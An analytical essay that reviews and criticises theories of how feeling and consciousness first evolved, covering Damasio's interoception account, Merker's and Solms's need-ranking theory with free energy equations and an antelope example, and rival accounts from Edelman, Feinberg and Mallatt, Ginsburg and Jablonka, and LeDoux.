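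They also suggest that such chemicals may cause small voltage changes, too weak to set off a nerve impulse, which could travel along the fibre and adjust how much transmitter it releases. The nerve would then carry a continuous, "analogue" signal as well as the all-or-nothing impulses that they compare to digital code. This is plausible over short distances, but in a thin fibre such a change dies away within about a millimetre, and the fibres from a person's stomach to the brainstem are hundreds of times longer. Signals from the stomach therefore have to reach the brainstem as ordinary impulses, whose timing the chemicals may have altered.

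**Ephaptic coupling** is the least certain part. When a nerve fibre is active, its electric field can make its neighbours slightly more or less likely to fire. Researchers have shown this in laboratory tissue, living animals and computer models. One study that Singer and Damasio cite concerns cells in the cerebellum, and people with severe damage to the cerebellum remain conscious. Singer and Damasio say that the nerves that sense the body's interior have all the attributes the effect requires, but that further research is needed to confirm that it occurs there and to clarify its role in affect.

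By contrast, nobody doubts that the brain's water sensors and a few other regions are open to the blood. The area postrema detects toxins in the blood and can trigger vomiting, and the brain exchanges hormones with the blood at the median eminence. The 2024 paper describes the interoceptive nuclei in general as unprotected, while the 2025 paper limits the claim to a few specialised regions closely connected to those nuclei, which is easier to defend.

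Thirst doesn't fit easily with Singer and Damasio's claim that interoception maps the body's state in real time. In Egan's scans, thirst faded while the signal beside the water sensors exposed to the blood persisted, so the feeling must depend on what the rest of the brain does with that signal.

The vagus nerve has several of these features. Fibres from different organs run intermixed along it, so they could influence one another before they reach the nucleus of the solitary tract, which Singer and Damasio call the first central hub for representing the self. Whether the fibres influence one another enough to matter is unknown.

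### From mingling to feeling

Even if the physiology is right, we can still ask why anyone feels the continuous, blended signal that the brain receives about the body's chemistry. In *Interoception and the origin of feelings* (2021), Carvalho and Damasio answer that the direct interaction between neural and bodily processes "plausibly" explains the subjective character of feelings.

Damasio argues that the usual division between perceiver and perceived breaks down in feeling, because the nervous system lies entirely inside the body it senses and can alter what it senses. When someone is injured, for example, the nervous system produces pain and also releases substances that reduce it. By contrast, a tree is separate from the person looking at it, and looking does not change it.

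This kind of closeness is common in the body, and most of it goes unfelt. In the blood-pressure reflex, the sensors are inside the body, many of the fibres lack myelin, and the response changes the pressure that the sensors detect. If mingling were enough for feeling, people should feel their blood pressure. Muscles pose a different problem, because they are also inside the body and the brain both senses and moves them, but Singer and Damasio group the sense of movement with vision and hearing, as part of the "modern mind".

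Analogue signalling isn't unique to the body's interior either. The light-sensitive cells of the eye signal with graded voltages rather than impulses, and the fibres that run from the nose to the brain have no myelin. Damasio might welcome the second example, since smells are often strongly pleasant or unpleasant, but the eye is harder to fit into his account.

The history of myelin raises a further difficulty. Lampreys and hagfish, the living jawless vertebrates, have none, so it probably evolved with the jawed vertebrates, well after the first fishes. Most invertebrates, including bumblebees, also lack it. If feeling is as old as Damasio thinks, neither the nerves for sight nor those for hunger had myelin when feeling began. So lack of myelin can't explain why bodily signals, rather than visual ones, became feelings first. The theory would have to rely on other differences, such as the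 regions open to the blood.

In a single cell, sensing and chemistry are not even separate, yet Damasio denies that bacteria feel, because they have no maps. He also denies that vision, which has excellent maps, is conscious without feeling. So his claim must be that feeling arises when an organism maps its own body using cells that are open to that body's chemistry. This proposal is coherent and fits much of what we know about mammals, but it doesn't explain why the combination should produce experience when neither part does so alone.

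The physiology better explains what bodily feelings are like. Singer and Damasio point out that feeling ill is diffuse, persistent and graded by the severity of the infection. A slow system that blends many chemical signals would produce such a state, while a fast, insulated system would be better for locating a pinprick on your finger. Given that people feel malaise, this blending may explain why the feeling is vague.

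In *Pondering “consciousness”*, a blog post written with ChatGPT, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad (2025) separates the problem of knowing which creatures feel from the problem of explaining why their abilities come with feeling. He thinks many authors, including Singer and Damasio, describe a useful function and then assume that it is felt. This criticism is fair, but it applies to almost every theory of consciousness, so it gives no reason to prefer a rival theory. LeDoux's work illustrates the gap between function and feeling more concretely. According to *The Four Realms of Existence. A New Theory of Being Human*, a review of his book of that name, he describes similar loops between the organs and the brain without mentioning feelings.

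In his 2021 book, Damasio took up the philosopher David Chalmers's question of why physical processes in the brain give rise to conscious experience. He replied that this is the wrong question, because the brain does not produce consciousness alone. However, the question is just as hard if we ask it about the brain and the body together. Damasio's argument that feelings help animals to act could explain why feeling spread once it existed, but not how open nerves first produced it.

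### Damage to the brainstem

When asked in 2026 why he had grown more confident, Damasio cited evidence from patients rather than from nerve fibres. He said that in numerous cases of complete loss of consciousness, every patient had brainstem damage, and that cortical damage does not abolish consciousness in the same way. He added that a patient with brainstem damage can have a mind that does not belong to anyone.

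These cases are good evidence that consciousness depends on the brainstem, but they don't show that it depends on bodily feeling. In the upper brainstem, the nuclei that keep the whole brain awake lie close to those that map the body. Damage there could end consciousness by shutting down arousal, even if feelings had no special role. We also can't confirm that such a patient has an ownerless mind, because the patient can't tell us.

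A drug that blocked the receptors along the vagal fibres while leaving their impulses and synapses intact would test the mingling hypothesis more directly. If Damasio is right, the drug should dull hunger or malaise more than it disturbs the reflexes that use the same nerve. If it weakened feelings and reflexes together, openness to the body would seem to be just another part of how the nervous system senses, with no special connection to feeling.

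## Merker and Solms: feeling as the ranking of needs under uncertainty

Damasio's theory is about how the body's signals reach the nervous system, whereas Björn Merker started from what an animal has to do with those signals. An animal can usually do only one thing at a time, so its brain has to decide which need to meet, where to go and how to move. Merker proposed that experience is the format in which the vertebrate brain brings these decisions together. Mark Solms built on this, arguing that an animal feels whichever need its brain has put first.

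### One bottleneck, three decisions

Merker's argument in *Consciousness without a cerebral cortex* (2007) starts from anatomy. The nerve cells that drive the muscles all lie in the midbrain or below it, so the forebrain can affect behaviour only through the narrow stretch of tissue joining it to the midbrain. The cortex handles a huge amount of information in parallel, while behaviour is a sequence of single acts, so most of that information must be lost on the way. Merker thinks structures around this bottleneck, which are older than the cortex, make the final selection.

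A narrow exit doesn't prove this, because the cortex could make the decision and send only the result. Merker's better evidence comes from electrical brain stimulation. Current in the midbrain and the region just in front of it tends to produce whole, natural-looking behaviour, such as exploring or defending, while current further up or down tends to produce fragments of behaviour.

Merker divides the problem into three decisions: which need matters most, which target to approach or avoid, and which action to take. He calls them the **selection triangle**, because each depends on the other two. Suppose a thirsty animal can see two pools. Which pool is better depends on which way the animal is already moving and how much energy it has left, and whether either is worth the trip depends on how thirsty it is. A brain that made the three decisions separately would often choose badly, so he argues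 that making them in a common framework is much more efficient.

This is hard because the information arrives in different forms. The eyes move in the head, so a spot on the retina doesn't correspond to a fixed direction in space. Limb position comes as joint angles and muscle lengths, and needs differ in kind as well as urgency.

Merker places the common framework in the roof of the midbrain. The **superior colliculus** there holds layered maps of visual, auditory and tactile space, which it uses to turn the eyes, head and body towards things. The hypothalamus and the periaqueductal grey supply information about needs, and the substantia nigra, another midbrain structure, supplies information about possible actions.

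### A body inside a world

Merker's central claim is that this framework takes the form of a simulation, run by the brain, in which a model body moves about inside a model world. The model world stays still when the eyes and head move, the model body and model world share one system of coordinates, and current needs bias what happens next. According to Merker, a brain that works this way is conscious, and the simulated body and world are what we ordinarily call reality.

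People seem to see from a single point behind the bridge of the nose, through one opening at the front of the head. Merker takes this as a sign that we experience a model, since someone actually looking out from that point would see the inside of their own skull. He thinks the point is the origin of the model's coordinates, which would also explain why we see everything from a viewpoint but never see the viewpoint itself.

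Feelings enter the simulation when they are relevant to what the animal does next. Breathing is automatic while blood gases stay within bounds. When they don't, the animal may have to clear its airway or climb out of a pit full of carbon dioxide, so its need for air affects its choice of target and action. Merker thinks this is why the need is felt as suffocation.

Solms counts Merker as an ally, though Merker is not strictly a body-first theorist. Merker links the framework to the evolution of mobile, image-forming eyes, and suggests that the first simulated world was a flat map of directions on which a target appeared as a moving spot. On this account, the first experience would have combined an urge, a body and a direction, so feeling and perceiving would have begun together. Merker also thinks jellyfish have no experience, because their nerve nets lack this arrangement.

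Merker's theory is difficult to test by damaging the brain. Monkeys with a damaged colliculus can still move their eyes to a target, but they make fewer kinds of eye movement and are hard to distract. Merker expected this sort of impoverishment, and compares the damaged brain to a good army that has lost its commander. But a theory that treats the colliculus as just one useful structure among several would predict much the same. He makes one riskier prediction, that the content of a person's consciousness can never change without activity in this midbrain system, even when the person's eyes stay still.

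Two commentaries published with the article object to its scope. David Edelman (2007), in *Consciousness without corticocentrism*, accepts that a cortex may not be strictly necessary but holds that complex interactions like those between thalamus and cortex were central to the appearance of consciousness. Morin (2007), in *Consciousness is more than wakefulness*, says that Merker's definition leaves out self-reflective thought. It does, but a theory about the first experiences can reasonably omit it. A larger gap is that Merker explains why experience has a viewpoint and a body in it, but not why a simulation with this structure should be an experience.

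### When reflexes run out

Solms tries to close that gap by starting from the needs. He sets out a four-step argument in *Précis of The Hidden Spring* (Solms, 2021), a summary of his book, and develops it in *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026).

First, reflexes and instincts handle the deviations that a species has met many times before. Human body temperature settles between 36.5 and 37.5 °C, and an overheated mammal sweats or pants without having to feel anything.

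Second, some deviations have no ready-made remedy. In a burning building, breathing harder doesn't help because the air is bad. The animal has to leave, and it can't have inherited knowledge of which way to turn in a building it has never seen.

Third, the animal needs to know how well it is doing while it can still change course. Otherwise, trapped animals would move more or less at random and only the lucky ones would survive. An animal that feels suffocation can notice it easing or getting worse as it moves, and can turn back if it gets worse. Solms thinks feeling exists to guide animals in this way, and that it makes voluntary action possible.

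Fourth, a complex animal has many needs but can't act voluntarily on all of them at once, so its brain has to rank them. Solms locates the ranking mainly in the periaqueductal grey, using Merker's triangle. The animal feels the prioritized need, and fixed routines deal with the rest. Someone giving a long lecture may not notice their bladder filling until the end, when they can relieve it, unless the need becomes acute enough to interrupt them. A terrified person may wet themselves without thinking about it.

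The third step can't be enough for feeling on Solms's own view. *E. coli* also steers by whether its situation is improving, so if this were enough, bacteria would feel, and Solms doesn't think that every organism feels. The difference has to come from the fourth step, in which the animal ranks several needs and adjusts its plans to circumstances.

### Three features of feeling

Solms and colleagues argue that a need the brain has prioritized feels like something because it already has the three features that make a state a feeling.

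It is **subjective**, because a lack of oxygen is bad for the animal that lacks it, not for the universe. They tie this to a **Markov blanket**, a statistical boundary between the inside of a system and everything else. The inside and outside influence each other only through this boundary, so the system never has direct access to the world. They place even the animal's own body outside the blanket, so the brain has to infer whether the body is short of oxygen.

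Feelings are **qualitatively distinct** from one another because needs are not interchangeable. If overheating and suffocation each stand at 8 out of 10, the animal can't add them into a "total need" of 16 out of 20 and reduce it by cooling off, since it would suffocate. The brain must track each need separately. Solms thinks this may be why thirst feels different from fear.

It is **selectively salient**, because only the prioritized need guides voluntary action at any given time.

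Solms and colleagues say that a state with these features just is a feeling. But they use each term in a thin sense that applies quite widely. For example, a medical record keeps weight, height and age separate without having three different experiences. The argument therefore depends on all three features occurring together in something that acts to keep itself alive.

### Choosing between water and food

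Solms states the theory in the terms of the **free energy principle**, which the neuroscientist Karl Friston developed. In this framework an animal has a model of the world that predicts what it will sense. The model includes the assumption that the animal will go on living as its kind does, so a dangerous state counts as an improbable one. **Variational free energy** measures how badly the model fits what the animal senses now. To choose between plans, or **policies**, the animal needs a forecast, and the **expected free energy** of a policy provides one:

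$$G(\pi) = -\sum_o Q(o\mid\pi)\,\ln P(o)\; -\; I(\pi)$$

Here $\pi$ is a policy and $o$ a possible outcome. $Q(o\mid\pi)$ is the probability the animal gives to that outcome if it follows the policy. $P(o)$ is the probability of the outcome for an animal that is living as it should, so it is high for preferred outcomes and low for dangerous ones. The first term is therefore the expected shortfall from preferred states. $I(\pi)$ is the expected information gain, meaning how much the animal expects the policy to change its beliefs about the hidden state of the world. A good policy has a low $G$, because its expected shortfall is small or its expected information gain is large.

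The animal then gives each policy a probability:

$$Q(\pi) = \frac{e^{-\gamma G(\pi)}}{\sum_{\pi'} e^{-\gamma G(\pi')}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over all policies $\pi'$ and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The number $\gamma$ is the **precision** of the policies, or how confident the animal is in the differences between them. When $\gamma$ is near zero, the animal chooses almost at random, and when $\gamma$ is large, it nearly always takes the policy with the lowest $G$. Precision also applies to sensory signals, where it is the inverse of their variance, so a precise signal changes the animal's beliefs more than a noisy one.

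As an example with invented numbers, suppose an antelope is very thirsty and slightly hungry. Its model assigns a probability of 0.99 to ending the day with enough water and 0.8 to ending it with enough food. It can stay and eat dry grass, which will certainly feed it but provides no water, or walk to a waterhole where there is nothing to eat. The waterhole has a 50 per cent chance of holding water, and the antelope will find out by going there.

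| Policy | Shortfall in water | Shortfall in food | Information gain | $G$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay and eat | 4.6 | 0.2 | 0 | 4.8 |
| Go to waterhole, 50% chance of water | 2.3 | 1.6 | 0.7 | 3.2 |
| Go to waterhole, 10% chance of water | 4.1 | 1.6 | 0.3 | 5.4 |

With the 50 per cent chance of finding water and a precision of 1, the antelope goes to the waterhole with a probability of 83 per cent. With a precision of 0.25, the probability falls to 60 per cent, so it hesitates although its needs and opportunities are the same. If the chance of finding water is only 10 per cent, it stays and eats with a probability of about 65 per cent, although it is as thirsty as before. As in the lecture example, a need can lose priority because nothing can be done about it.

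An acute need can regain priority in the calculation too. With the 10 per cent chance of water, the antelope sets off for the waterhole once its model gives less than about a 1 in 40,000 probability to ending the day without water. But if there is no chance of water, the antelope eats however thirsty it is. This is a problem for Solms, because people adrift at sea without fresh water go on being tormented by thirst. He could reply that they feel thirst because they have no confident plan for relieving it. That is reasonable, but then the felt need is the one the animal is most uncertain how to meet, which may not be the need its best plan serves.

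The calculation also adds the two shortfalls together, although Solms says that needs can't be reduced to a sum. He and his colleagues accept that the agent must calculate a single number to choose a policy, but they argue that it does so from a model in which the needs remain separate. The formula can include hard limits too, because the penalty for an outcome grows without bound as its probability approaches zero, so no amount of food can make up for certain death by thirst.

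### Valence as a rate of change

For Solms, rising confidence that the current plan will meet the need feels good and falling confidence feels bad. He writes that all consciousness is "felt uncertainty". In this framework, the confidence is in the prediction that the animal will survive. Someone who is certain to die has lost as much of that confidence as possible, and so may feel terrible despite having no uncertainty about the outcome.

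Thirst gives the idea some support, since it fades before the blood has recovered, as we would expect if the feeling followed a prediction about the body rather than its present state. But drinking also lowers vasopressin release before the blood changes, which nobody feels, so prediction seems to be part of how the body handles water in general.

Others have proposed more exact definitions of valence. In 2013, Mateus Joffily and Giorgio Coricelli defined it as the negative rate of change of variational free energy over time:

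$$\text{valence} = -\frac{dF}{dt}, \qquad F = D\big[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s\mid o)\big] - \ln P(o)$$

In the expression for $F$, $s$ is the hidden state of the world and $o$ is what the animal now senses. $D$ measures how far the animal's beliefs, $Q(s)$, are from the best inference it could draw, $P(s\mid o)$. The last term is larger when the sensation is more surprising. On this view, things feel good while the match between the animal's model and its sensations is improving, and bad while it is getting worse.

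Casper Hesp and colleagues proposed in 2021 that valence reflects changes in the animal's confidence in its own model of how to act, which is the precision $\gamma$ above. In the usual form of the mathematics, this confidence rises when new evidence moves belief towards policies with lower expected free energy. The size of the change depends on

$$\sum_\pi \big[Q_0(\pi) - Q(\pi)\big]\,G(\pi)$$

where $Q_0(\pi)$ is the probability of a policy before the evidence and $Q(\pi)$ its probability afterwards. If the antelope sees birds rising from the waterhole and the probability of going there increases from 0.83 to 0.95, the sum is about 0.19, which is positive valence. If it sees vultures and the probability falls, the sum is negative.

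The newest definition, in *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (Balduzzi, 2026), doesn't need a model of the world. A **Jacobian** is a table of numbers that records how much each of a system's actions would change if each of its internal settings changed slightly. Balduzzi takes the overall size of this table, $\|J\|$, as a measure of how responsive the system is. He writes $\lambda = \ln\|J\|$, which falls to minus infinity when nothing in the system responds any longer, roughly at death. His definition is

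$$v = \sum_k \frac{\partial \lambda}{\partial u_k}\,\frac{du_k}{dt}$$

where $v$ is valence and each $u_k$ is an internal signal, such as the activity of a pain receptor or a signal of how much energy the body has left. Each signal contributes its effect on responsiveness multiplied by how fast the signal is changing. Changes in responsiveness that bypass these signals don't count, and this is how Balduzzi explains why going under a general anaesthetic doesn't feel terrible.

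In his simplest model, responsiveness is proportional to $E/(E+E_0)$, where $E$ is the energy reserve and $E_0$ a constant. If $E_0$ is 1, a meal that raises the reserve from 1 to 2 increases $\lambda$ by 0.29, while the same meal increases $\lambda$ by only 0.01 if the reserve starts at 9. So the model correctly makes food much more pleasant to a hungry animal than to a well-fed one. When Balduzzi blocks the reserve signal in a simulation, the reserve runs down but valence stays at zero, though he acknowledges that this only illustrates the definition.

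In a more informative simulation, he let a model body learn how its activity should respond to injury, with the goal of keeping the body going. It learned to rest, and the more an injury harmed the body, the more negative the valence. When he trained the body to maximise responsiveness instead, injury had a positive valence at first, and then the energy reserve collapsed. So Balduzzi's measure tracks the body's welfare only if learning or evolution has tuned the system to maintain its body.

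The three definitions give different answers when the antelope arrives and finds dry mud. For Joffily and Coricelli, the surprise has negative valence, but as the animal updates its beliefs, its free energy falls and valence turns positive, even though it is still thirsty. On Hesp's account, valence is negative because the plan has failed. On Balduzzi's, it is negative if the antelope now forecasts a lower reserve, and the same forecast feels worse the closer the animal is to death. Balduzzi's and Hesp's accounts seem closer to the truth in this case.

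All three define valence as a rate, so a steady state should feel neutral. Yet an hour of unchanging thirst is still unpleasant. Balduzzi replies that a lasting feeling requires a lasting change in the signals behind it, and points out that weak constant pain does fade. He accepts that pain which persists while its signals stay constant would count against his view. Solms is less clear. He sometimes ties pleasure and unpleasure to movement towards and away from the preferred state, but sometimes describes an error of 8 out of 10 as worse than one of 5, which makes valence depend on a level rather than a rate.

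### From the equations to the feeling

The mathematics shows that an agent can weigh separate needs, take account of opportunities, value information and lose confidence in a failing plan. It can also be wrong about its own body, because it has to infer the body's condition from limited signals. None of the equations contains a term for experience, and calculating $G$ for an antelope on paper produces no thirst. Solms could fairly reply that feeling requires a system whose own survival depends on the result, but that condition isn't part of the mathematics, and we would still need a reason to think that meeting it produces feeling.

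*The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle* gives Solms's main reason for starting with feeling. He thinks researchers made consciousness look inexplicable by starting with vision, which can work without awareness, whereas he says a feeling cannot exist unless someone feels it. Even if this is true, it leaves open whether an unfelt state could do the same job as a feeling.

Solms and colleagues also compare colours with pleasure and pain. Swapping your experience of red with my experience of green need not change how either of us behaves, but swapping pleasure with pain would lead us to make disastrous choices. They cite the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who agrees that a creature could not have all the workings of affect without the feeling. But they concede in a footnote that the swap shows only that if an affect is conscious, there are constraints on what it feels like.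 This leaves open whether the affect is conscious, which is the question at issue.

The body also releases vasopressin after heavy blood loss, which can keep levels of the hormone high even when the blood has become too dilute. So an unfelt mechanism can handle two different needs and let one override the other depending on circumstances. Solms would class this as a fixed routine. If so, separate needs and a context-dependent ranking are not enough for feeling, and his account depends on the flexible adjustment of confidence.

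The neuroscientist Anil Seth raises this point in *Mixed feelings about a hard problem*, his NeuroBanter review of Solms's book. He agrees that consciousness is closely tied to regulating a living body, but objects that researchers usually associate adjusting precision with attention, which is not the same as consciousness. I think this is the most serious published objection. Solms and colleagues describe prioritization as the basis of selective focus, so their theory may explain which need gets an animal's attention without explaining why the animal feels it. As one piece of evidence that consciousness in general follows uncertainty, they note that a line held perfectly still on the retina soon disappears from view. But cells in the eye respond mainly to change, which could explain the fading by itself.

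Ing, Uttarwar and colleagues (2024), in *Consciousness, Cortex, and Neuropsychoanalysis*, ask why a statistical need to optimise precision should give rise to experience. They read Solms as answering that needs can't be added up, so a complex creature has to register them as different feelings. They also report that he challenges theories on which consciousness comes from integrating information by asking why the internet isn't conscious if integration is enough. Solms's critics can ask a similar question about free energy. *The Awareness-First Theory* describes the free energy principle as covering any system that persists in a changing environment, including single cells, and most people don't think all of these are conscious.

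Solms replies that the free energy principle is not his criterion for consciousness. He says that a Markov blanket gives a system a point of view, but that the only sentient self-organizing systems are those that have several needs, meet them flexibly, and must keep testing their surroundings in relation to those needs. This answers the objection, but it also means that the principle does little to support his claim about feeling. The same equations describe systems that feel and systems that don't, so his case rests on the additional conditions.

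Seth has since argued that consciousness depends on being alive. Solms and colleagues respond that the principles Seth relies on, such as active inference and homeostasis, could operate in other materials, and they are building a simple artificial agent based on them. They don't think the agent's behaviour could show whether it feels, because a "hijacked" reward signal would produce the same behaviour. They would examine its mechanism instead, but that helps only if we already know which mechanisms come with feeling.

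Solms accepts that some unconscious mechanism might have done the same job as feeling. He compares feeling to legs. Animals can get around in other ways, but we have legs because they worked for our ancestors. This is a good explanation of why evolution used feeling rather than something else. But it doesn't help with the bridging claim, because we can see how legs produce walking, whereas no one has yet shown how ranking needs under uncertainty produces a feeling.

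## Rival accounts of what the first experiences were

Denton, Panksepp, Damasio and Solms all start from the animal's own state. Most rival theories start from how an animal deals with the world around it, for example by recognising danger, keeping track of where it is as it moves or learning what to expect. Their proponents mostly accept that animals were regulating their water and avoiding damage long before they could do these things, but doubt that this regulation felt like anything to an animal that could not yet perceive.

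### Scenes and images

Gerald Edelman thought that experience began with a perceived scene linked to memory. In one example, an animal in the jungle hears a growl just as the wind shifts and the light fades, and it runs. No physical law connects the three events, but they happened together the last time the animal met a tiger. To combine them, brain areas that sort present sights and sounds must exchange signals with areas that store what was good or bad in the past. Edelman called this exchange re-entry, and *Ausubel’s meaningful learning re-visited* quotes his description of it as the brain "speaking to itself". He thought the necessary connections developed around the time mammals and birds diverged from reptiles, long after the first vertebrates.

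The structures that register bodily needs are older than these re-entrant connections. Edelman thought the structures were essential because they supply the sense of good and bad in an animal's memories, but that they worked unconsciously until re-entry joined them to perception. On his view, an early vertebrate short of water would have looked for it without feeling thirsty. Someone lying ill in a dark, silent room can still feel terrible while perceiving almost nothing around them. But that person's brain is full of re-entrant connections, so the case doesn't show that an animal without them could feel ill.

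Feinberg and Mallatt (2013), in *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period*, date the first experiences to more than 520 million years ago. Their marker for experience is a map in which neighbouring points on the retina connect to neighbouring points in the brain, a layout preserved through several stages of processing. All living vertebrates have such maps, so their common ancestor probably did too. Feinberg and Mallatt suggest that vision may have been the first conscious sense, and that brains able to map both the outside world and the body's interior came later, as other senses were added.

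But a map can work without any experience. After damage to the visual cortex, some people can respond accurately to objects that they say they don't see, a condition called blindsight. Fitch and colleagues describe how the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey found similar abilities in Helen, a monkey whose visual cortex had been removed. The maps in the midbrain survive this damage, so they don't seem to be enough for conscious sight, at least in primates.

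Feinberg and Mallatt later gave affect its own test. *Debunking a myth*, which Mallatt co-wrote, requires an animal to learn a brand-new behaviour that uses its whole body, as when a rat learns to walk to a lever and press it for food. The rat is attracted to the food at first and later acts on its memory of the reward, and the paper takes both as signs of feeling. According to *Subjectivity “Demystified”*, vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses) meet the criteria for both images and affects. Feinberg and Mallatt therefore no longer need vision to have come first, but their tests don't favour putting affect first either. The affect test also assumes that an animal must feel a reward to learn a complex behaviour from it, which Panksepp's critics dispute.

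### Movement and the self

An animal changes what it senses when it moves. When your eyes turn, the image slides across the retina, but the room seems to stay still. The usual explanation is that the brain sends a copy of the movement command, called an **efference copy**, to its sensory areas, which use it to discount the expected change. If you close one eye and gently push the side of the other with a finger, the room seems to move, because the eye has shifted without the usual command.

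Jékely, Godfrey-Smith and Keijzer (2021), in *Reafference and the origin of the self in early nervous system evolution*, argue that much early sensing responded to the animal's own actions. They find such sensing even in sponges, which have no neurons, so it can't be enough for experience by itself. Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher, ties experience to the more complex sensing, movement and evaluation of the first vertebrates, arthropods and similar animals. An experience has to be someone's, and an animal that can tell its own actions from outside events has the beginnings of a point of view, which thirst by itself doesn't provide.

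Godfrey-Smith leaves room for both perception and bodily feeling. *Consciousness in active inference* quotes his suggestion that having a point of view and distinguishing good from bad may be two separate sides of experience. He notes that some spiders perceive a great deal but show little sign of complex motivation. If one side can exist without the other, the two may have appeared in a different order in different branches of the animal kingdom.

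Vallortigara (2021), in *The Efference Copy Signal as a Key Mechanism for Consciousness*, gives the efference copy a more direct role in feeling. He starts from the eighteenth-century philosopher Thomas Reid, who held that the senses make us both feel and perceive, so that a touch on the arm is a feeling in the arm and also a sign of something outside. He also draws on Humphrey, who argues in *Phenomenal consciousness* that sensations began as actions. In Humphrey's account, an amoeba-like animal reacts one way to stimulation that is good for it and another way to stimulation that is bad, and only much later do its descendants feel the reaction as a sensation. Vallortigara proposes that a modified form of the efference copy turns such a reaction into a feeling. The smallest circuit he describes for this has three neurons, so on his account single cells could not have feelings but very simple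 animals might.

In Vallortigara's account, the first experience would be bodily and would have a good or bad character, which puts him closer to the affect-first camp than Edelman is. Unlike that camp, he thinks the feeling begins with stimulation from outside, such as a touch, and depends on the animal being able to move. But efference copies also have many effects that are not felt, such as helping to keep the visual scene stable during thousands of eye movements a day. Vallortigara therefore relies on the evaluation of signals as good or bad to explain why some of them are felt.

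Colin Klein and Andrew Barron once extended Merker's theory to insects, but their *Phenomenal interface theory* (2025) drops his assumption that the brain needs a simple map of the body in the world. Their example is a foraging bee. She has to choose between nectar and pollen, avoid predators, allow for gusts of wind and save enough energy to get home, and she gets the reward only when she returns to the hive. Her brain must combine what she senses, the state of her body and what she has learned about the value of things. It then estimates several values for each possible action. A nearby clover patch might score well for nectar, badly for pollen and moderately for danger.

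Klein and Barron call the system that does this a **phenomenal interface**. In insects, they think it consists mainly of two brain regions. The central complex corrects for the insect's motion and tracks its heading, while the mushroom bodies store learned values. Hunger changes those values, so the smell of food attracts a fly only when it needs to eat. On this account, the first experience was of a world perceived from the animal's own position, in which some things were attractive and others aversive. Klein and Barron think all vertebrates and some invertebrates have such experiences. Bacteria and simple worms probably don't, because an animal that just follows a chemical gradient has little need to correct for its own movement.

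Klein and Barron think that the bee's hunger can't guide action until the interface combines it with the options around her. Solms agrees that opportunities matter, but he places feeling at the point where the brain ranks the needs. Klein and Barron place experience one step earlier, where the brain works out the values, before it chooses between them. So the two theories could differ on whether an animal is having an experience when it has perceived and valued its options but not yet settled on a priority.

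Klein and Barron openly assume that this kind of processing is sufficient for experience. They compare themselves to the geneticist Thomas Hunt Morgan, who used positions on chromosomes to explain why some traits are inherited together, before anyone knew how chromosomes carried heredity. This is a reasonable way to begin a research programme, but Morgan could breed flies and count how many offspring had each trait, and nobody can yet count experiences in a comparable way.

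### Learning without limits

Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka modelled their theory on the Hungarian chemist Tibor Gánti's work on the origin of life. According to *Consciousness*, Gánti listed eight capacities, including metabolism, growth and reproduction, that scientists with very different theories would accept as jointly sufficient for life. He then looked for a single trait that any system with all eight would show, and chose unlimited heredity, the ability to pass on an open-ended range of variations.

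*The evolutionary origins of the Global Neuronal Workspace in vertebrates* gives the corresponding list for consciousness, including binding different features into one experience, holding information over time, attention, assigning value flexibly, and telling oneself apart from others. Ginsburg and Jablonka use **unlimited associative learning** as the marker for the whole set. A sea slug can learn that a touch predicts a shock, but an animal with unlimited learning can also learn that a new combination of shape, colour and smell predicts food when none of them does so alone. It can then use what it has learned to learn something else, or revise it when the food turns bad. Ginsburg and Jablonka find this ability in all vertebrates, some arthropods and cephalopods, and think it evolved several times, beginning in the Cambrian.

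Bronfman, Ginsburg and Jablonka (2016), in *The Transition to Minimal Consciousness through the Evolution of Associative Learning*, count sights, smells, pain, hunger and the sense of bodily position equally as minimal consciousness. In their view, inner and outer experiences arose together, so bodily feeling did not come first. An animal must be able to pick out an object to attach a flexible value to it, and perceiving objects is of little use without the ability to value them.

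*Unlimited Associative Learning and the origins of consciousness* (Birch, Ginsburg and Jablonka, 2020) calls unlimited associative learning a "transition marker", meant to show that the transition to consciousness is complete. An animal that failed a test for it might still feel thirst, so an affect-first theorist can accept the marker and claim that the first feelings came earlier. It is also unclear how much learning requires experience. *In Search of the Origins of Consciousness* discusses evidence that people can learn to fear images shown too briefly to see. This is a simple kind of learning, so it doesn't refute Ginsburg and Jablonka, but it shows that learning from something bad is not by itself a sign of consciously perceiving it.

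### Old circuits and new feelings

Joseph LeDoux separates survival from feeling more sharply than anyone else here. *As soon as there was life, there was danger* (LeDoux, 2022) argues that the ability to detect and respond to danger may be as old as life. Even bacteria move away from harmful chemicals. In his view, humans inherited a defensive survival circuit from earlier mammals, but cognitive circuits in the cortex produce fear. *Piecing together the puzzle of emotional consciousness* calls his account a "higher-order" theory, meaning that an emotion is felt only when the brain forms a further representation of its own state.

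LeDoux relies on experiments that compare the processing of a stimulus with and without awareness. According to *The hatching of consciousness*, he thinks only this comparison can show what conscious processing adds, and that verbal report is the best evidence that someone was aware of a stimulus. On this view, the affect-first argument from behaviour fails because the survival circuit would make an animal escape from danger even without any feeling.

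LeDoux's account of the earliest feelings partly resembles Denton's. In recent work summarised by Fitch and colleagues, he suggests that other mammals may have "anoetic" states, which are like gut feelings with no specific content. These would arise when the cortex on the inner face of the brain represents the states of deeper regions. LeDoux isn't sure that these states amount to conscious experience. If they do, something like a bodily feeling still came first, but much later than Denton thought.

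*The Affective Core of the Self*, a commentary sympathetic to Panksepp, argues that LeDoux goes too far in reserving emotion for humans, because an emotion's good or bad tone is set before human cognition appraises it. LeDoux's best test also relies on verbal reports, so animals would fail it whether or not they felt anything. But his caution applies to affect in general, not just fear. Some psychologists deny that animals have human emotions such as fear but still credit them with simple good and bad feelings. Viola (2017), in *Constructing nonhuman animal emotion*, objects that scientists validated the measure of these simpler feelings using people's descriptions of their own feelings. Inferring them from an animal's behaviour is therefore no safer than inferring fear.

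### A near ally

Albert Newen and Carlos Montemayor mostly agree with Denton. In *Three types of phenomenal consciousness and their functional roles*, they call the first form of consciousness **basic arousal**, a sensitivity to pain, pleasure and similar states that doesn't require focused attention. They think it evolved early, at least in vertebrates, as an alarm for sudden threats to the body. Your hand pulls back from a hot stove before you feel the pain, so the pain isn't needed for the withdrawal. Newen and Montemayor think the pain makes you protect the hand while it heals and avoid anything similar after a single burn. Focused attention came later and depends on the cortex.

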